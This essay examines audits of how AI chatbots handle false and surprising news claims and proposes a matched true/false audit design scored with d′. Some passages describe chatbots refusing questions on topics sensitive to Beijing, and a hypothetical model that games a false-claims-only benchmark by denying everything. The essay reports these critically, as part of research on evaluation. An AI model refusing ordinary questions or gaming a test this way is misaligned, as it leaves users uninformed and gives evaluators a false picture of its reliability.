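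Prompts that request misinformation also complicate an audit, because a chatbot can write a hoax on request without accepting it as true. NewsGuard defends these prompts in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* on the grounds that propagandists use chatbots this way. They do, but an audit of how assistants weigh evidence should report those answers separately.

### Refusals, languages and propaganda

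In a 2026 NewsGuard audit, Lin and Blachez asked 11 chatbots about ten false pro-China claims in English and Mandarin (*Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, 2026). Excluding prompts that requested misinformation, the chatbots repeated the claims 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. In English, for example, Mistral's chatbot found "no credible, widely reported evidence" that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. In Mandarin, it confirmed the petition, citing Chinese state media. The claim was the same, but the chatbot had found different sources in each language.

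The results for single chatbots are less reliable, because each gave only 20 such answers per language. Meta's chatbot was "2.5 times likelier" to repeat a falsehood in Mandarin, but that means five wrong answers instead of two. The list of systems includes Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0, although newer versions of both were available by then.

A month later NewsGuard found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to refute pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones (Lin and Blachez, 2026, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*). The Chinese chatbots refused to answer 24% of the time and the Western ones 0.5% (Mediaweek, 2026, *Study*). Subtracting these refusals leaves about 29% and 23.5% of answers that repeated the claim, so refusals account for roughly four-fifths of the gap between the two failure rates.

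Those refusals differ from a newsroom's decision to hold a story until it has better evidence, because a chatbot that avoids a subject Beijing considers sensitive will presumably avoid it however good the evidence gets. An audit could tell the two apart by giving the chatbot better evidence and asking again.

Unlike the other audits, one by NPR and NewsGuard compared chatbots with search engines. In July 2026 they put 30 questions to six chatbots and to search engines, with two questions for each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran. The chatbots refuted the stories about three-quarters of the time. They left a story completely unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. Search results counted as leaving a story unchallenged if every relevant link on the first page repeated it. The AI summaries above the search results did worse than the links, so someone who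 uses a search engine to avoid chatbots but reads only the summary may be worse off.

NPR's reviewers checked whether each chatbot answer began correctly, analysed the claim or its sourcing accurately, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that met only some of these conditions counted as muddled. Meta AI, for instance, attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine Le Point, and mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. Le Point had never published the story; a video had impersonated the magazine. Attribution helps readers only if somebody has checked that the named source made the claim.

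### Why the failure rates don't compare

The largest audit by journalists used ordinary news questions, such as who the Pope is. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist (2025) report in *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* that 45% of the answers had a significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and 20% of answers had major factual errors, according to the German broadcaster DW. In another audit, Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, about 30% of answers contained at least one factual error, such as a wrong date.

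These audits differ in their questions and in what they count as failure.

| Audit | Questions | What counts as failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | Ten false claims, three prompts each | Repeating the claim or not answering | 35% |
| Lin and Blachez, July 2026, in English | Ten pro-China false claims, two prompts each | Repeating the claim | 24% |
| NPR, July 2026, chatbots only | 15 false stories from three states, two questions each | Missing any of three conditions | about 25% |
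| *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit*, 2025 | Ordinary news questions | Any significant problem | 45% |
| Forum AI | News questions | At least one factual error | about 30% |
| Suzgun and colleagues, February 2026 | Details from that day's news, with five options | Choosing a wrong option | 12% |

An answer that refutes a hoax but gets a date wrong passes NewsGuard's test and fails Forum AI's. Question format alone can also change the measured rate substantially. On the same 850 items, Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots' accuracy was 87% with answer options and about 70% without them.

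Full Fact lists 39 major errors but doesn't report how many answers it checked, so readers can't calculate an error rate. The count is also ambiguous, because some entries cover the same mistake made by as many as four models.

Full Fact's design is more useful than its total because its reporters asked about each claim just before publishing a fact check and again afterwards, which showed whether new evidence changed the answer. It often did. For example, every model that had accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair window gave a correct answer the second time. But two Gemini models still described an AI-generated image of the Earth as real after the fact check appeared.

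### What an audit of false claims misses

An assistant that answered "That didn't happen" to every question would get a perfect score from NewsGuard. ChatGPT gave that answer when WIRED asked about the capture of Maduro. NewsGuard's analysts would have counted the answer as a successful debunk if the capture had been a hoax.

The scoring also discourages chatbots from withholding judgment. A chatbot fails if it says it doesn't have enough context to judge a claim, just as it does if it repeats the claim. This is defensible for the claims NewsGuard uses, since it has already shown that they are false and evidence against them is usually available. But training a model to maximise the score would reward it for denying claims over admitting ignorance.

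Other audits do catch false denials, mostly by accident. Full Fact's list includes Grok's false claim that the party Reform UK had not promised to keep free prescriptions in Wales. During the EBU study, the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. Two had spent more than nine months on the International Space Station after their spacecraft malfunctioned, but Gemini called this "a misconception" and listed "possible reasons for your confusion", such as science fiction films.

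Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist classify Gemini's answer as "inappropriate tone". The tone was poor, but the answer also denied a true event. Their toolkit has categories for outdated information and for refusing to answer, but none for such denials, so nobody can use it to count them. The closest category is faulty reasoning. In the example given there, Perplexity found no mention of a Nazi salute by Elon Musk on one Georgian broadcaster's website and concluded that he had not made one.

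Suzgun and colleagues came closest to testing both errors. Besides their questions about true news, they wrote 100 with one altered detail. One asked about the six survivors of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, but one of its answer choices described the nine victims. The correct choice was usually "insufficient information". GPT-5 answered 88% of the ordinary questions correctly and 19% of the altered ones, so either figure alone would give a misleading picture of its reliability. But the researchers didn't choose the true stories for being startling, and they meant the altered details to be easy to miss, so neither set shows how an assistant treats news that sounds impossible.

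### One hundred true claims and one hundred false ones

A better audit would use equal numbers of true and false claims that seem equally surprising. Auditors could build these claims in the same way as the matched pairs proposed for training, as long as no developer had trained on the claims used in the audit.

Suppose a model accepts 80 of 100 true claims and 25 of 100 false ones. Psychologists summarise such results with a sensitivity score called d-prime, written d′. It treats the model as giving each claim a score for how well supported it seems and accepting those above some threshold. d′ is the distance between the average scores of true and false claims, measured in standard deviations. If z(*p*) is the point on a standard normal curve with a proportion *p* of the curve below it, then:

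d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.25) = 0.84 + 0.67 ≈ 1.5

A model that accepts true and false claims at the same rate has a d′ of 0, whatever that rate is. The table compares this model (A) with three others.

| Model | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Score on false claims alone | d′ | Share of accepted claims that are true, if 1 in 20 is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 25 | 75% | 1.5 | 14% |
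| B, more cautious | 45 | 5 | 95% | 1.5 | 32% |
| C, denies everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | accepts none |
| D, better at checking | 90 | 5 | 95% | 2.9 | 49% |

(The formula breaks down at exactly 0%, so auditors usually add half a claim to each count. Model C's two rates are then equal and its d′ is 0.)

If an audit tests only false claims, C ranks first and B and D look the same, although B rejects more than half of the true claims. The d′ column shows that B is no better than A at telling true claims from false ones and just has a higher threshold for accepting a claim.

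The last column matters because users won't bring equal numbers of true and false claims. If one in twenty of their surprising claims is true, 2,000 claims will include 100 true ones and 1,900 false ones. A accepts 80 of the true claims and 475 of the false ones, so only about 14% of the 555 claims it accepts are true. Raising A's threshold until half of the claims it accepted were true would mean accepting only about 23 of every 100 true claims. Better checking is the only way to increase both the share of accepted claims that are true and the share of true claims that are accepted. The one-in-twenty rate is a guess, and companies could estimate the real one from a sample of conversations.

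Two hundred claims are enough to expose model C, but not to rank similar models. Model A's d′ has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.4, so the audit couldn't reliably distinguish it from a model with a d′ of 1.7 unless it compared the two claim by claim.

Auditors should also report how often the model accepted, attributed, held and denied claims, separately for true and false claims. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether A held on 15 of the 20 true claims it didn't accept and denied five, or denied all 20, which would be far worse. To calculate d′ at several thresholds, auditors can ask the model for probabilities in another run.

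The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture would make a good true item. The conjecture, open since 2002, concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. OpenAI released a proof on 6 October 2026, along with a version that a computer can check, as Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). The training data of any model trained before then will describe the conjecture as unproved many times. It may also include announcements of famous proofs that failed within days. One of those, from about the same time, would make a suitable false item to pair with it.

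### Dates, searches and copies

The proof tests how a model handles new information only if the model's training ended before October 2026. For later models, it tests memory. Auditors need to record each event's date and each model's cutoff, and report results separately for claims from before and after the cutoff. They should also include claims about stable facts, because otherwise a model could do well by treating everything as changed.

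Auditors also need to save the web pages available on the day of the audit. NewsGuard warns that repeating one of its audits weeks later will give different results, partly because new fact checks will have appeared. A saved set gives every model the same evidence, but auditors also need a live test to measure how well a company's own search tool works.

In the study by Suzgun and colleagues, turning off search reduced accuracy on American and Canadian news from 89–97% to 51–61%. The questions had five options, so some of the remaining correct answers were lucky guesses. A fairer test without search would let the model withhold judgment. Testing each claim in three ways would also help show where the error arises.

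| Set-up | Best response to true news from after the cutoff | What a flat denial suggests |
|---|---|---|
| No search tool | Hold, and give the cutoff | The model is overconfident in old information |
| A search tool the model may use | Search, then accept | It didn't search, or searched badly |
| Saved pages already in the prompt | Accept | It discounted good evidence |

ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture probably belongs in the second row. Gemini's suspicion that its search results were satire belongs in the third. An audit that recorded only the wrong answer would not have distinguished between the two.

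Auditors who supply the pages can also vary the number of independent sources. A model might see one report of a claim, the same report printed by three outlets, or three reports from journalists who each did their own work. Some of the independent reports should contradict the claim, as they would in life. If one report gives a model a d′ of 1.5, three equally good independent reports should multiply that by √3, to about 2.6, while three copies should leave it at 1.5. A model that becomes more willing to accept claims after seeing copies is treating each copy as additional evidence.

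Each claim would then need five runs, one without search, one with live search and three with different sets of saved pages. That makes 1,000 runs for each assistant, which a university group could afford.

### Scoring how the model reached its answer

Model C judges every false claim correctly without looking at any evidence. To identify such answers, auditors have to score the steps the model took as well as its verdict.

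Suzgun and colleagues scored whether a model detected the altered detail separately from whether its final answer was right. Grok 4 detected only 59% of the alterations but got 70% of the answers right. Claude 4.5 Sonnet detected 78% but got only 46% right, because it often detected the problem and then chose a wrong option. A reader using Grok would have gotten the right answer more often, but with fewer warnings that the question was faulty.

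An audit of surprising claims should record whether the model searched, whether any query left out the claim, and whether the cited pages contained what the model attributed to them. NPR mentions research in which about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews lacked support in the cited sources. An example in the toolkit shows why an audit should also check whether sources are independent. The Belgian broadcaster RTBF found that Perplexity credited it with articles that came almost entirely from news agencies. An assistant that does this could easily count RTBF and the agency as two sources.

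Auditors also need a standard for good conduct, and one option is the rules that developers publish. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models against rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A language model wrote test prompts for each of 118 rules, and the researchers kept 20 per rule, for 2,360 in all. The tested models answered these prompts, and other models judged whether each answer followed the rule.

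The main measure was how often each company's model followed the company's own rules, as judged by the company's own model. Anthropic scored 82%, OpenAI 76% and Google 64%. The researchers consider this a minimum that any company should meet, because both the rules and the judge are its own. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

The method could be applied to rules about uncertainty and false premises, such as those in OpenAI's Model Spec, but automated judges may follow the wording of a rule too closely. One OpenAI rule told the assistant to prevent imminent harm but to offer only disclaimers and generic advice, and the judges failed answers that explained how to perform CPR. Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording of the rule, since CPR would have prevented the harm.

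A more serious problem with surprising news is that the judge's own information may be out of date. Suppose the rule is to correct false premises, and a user asks why American troops captured Maduro. A judge whose training ended in 2024 may treat the premise as false and pass an assistant that denies it. A judge from the same company is especially likely to share the assistant's mistake. The judge therefore needs the current date and the auditors' answer key, and people should check a sample of its decisions. Half the test prompts for this rule should have true premises, so that an assistant can't appear to follow it by correcting every premise.

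### Secret questions and independent auditors

After NPR told Microsoft which questions Bing's summaries had failed, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. That protects anyone who types the same words, but Bing may handle the next false story no better. If NPR repeated the test with its old questions, Bing would appear to have improved even if it hadn't.

Auditors should use new claims in every round and keep them secret until the round is over. Companies can see what people type into their products, so they can see even a secret claim once an auditor has used it. The news provides a steady supply of new claims.

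If auditors keep their questions secret, outsiders can't check whether the questions were fair. NewsGuard offers researchers fresh claims and prompts on request, which helps them test for the same weakness but not check the original score. It would be better for auditors to publish the questions, answers and saved pages after each round. They could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions beforehand, to prove that they didn't swap any after seeing the results.

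AI companies shouldn't be the only ones running these tests. CJR's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (2025) cites a study of one popular ranking, which found that companies privately tested many versions of a model and released only the best scores. With enough versions, one will do well by luck. The article recommends that newsrooms design tests around their own work and share the expense.

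Outside auditors have interests too. NewsGuard sells data that AI companies can use to fine-tune and restrict their models, so alarming results may help its sales. Public broadcasters compete with assistants for audiences, and in the EBU study they judged how assistants had used the broadcasters' own journalism. These interests don't make the findings wrong, but they are reasons to have someone else check the scoring. For example, fact-checkers in several countries could propose the claims, while a university group that sells nothing to AI companies ran the tests and held the answers. Using several countries matters because a coup that astonishes readers in London may not surprise people who follow the local press.

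Auditors should test the products that people use, which would answer the companies' objection to Full Fact's use of developer channels. A company that raises this objection should be willing to disclose which model and search settings the public gets, since Full Fact couldn't find out which versions people were using.

A single day's test can mislead as well. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored the answers on five criteria, including consistency and whether the chatbot recognised that its information might be out of date. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions, but chatbots sometimes presented outdated rules or figures as current. An audit of surprising claims could repeat each question daily for the first week after an event and record how many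 days an assistant takes to stop denying that it happened.
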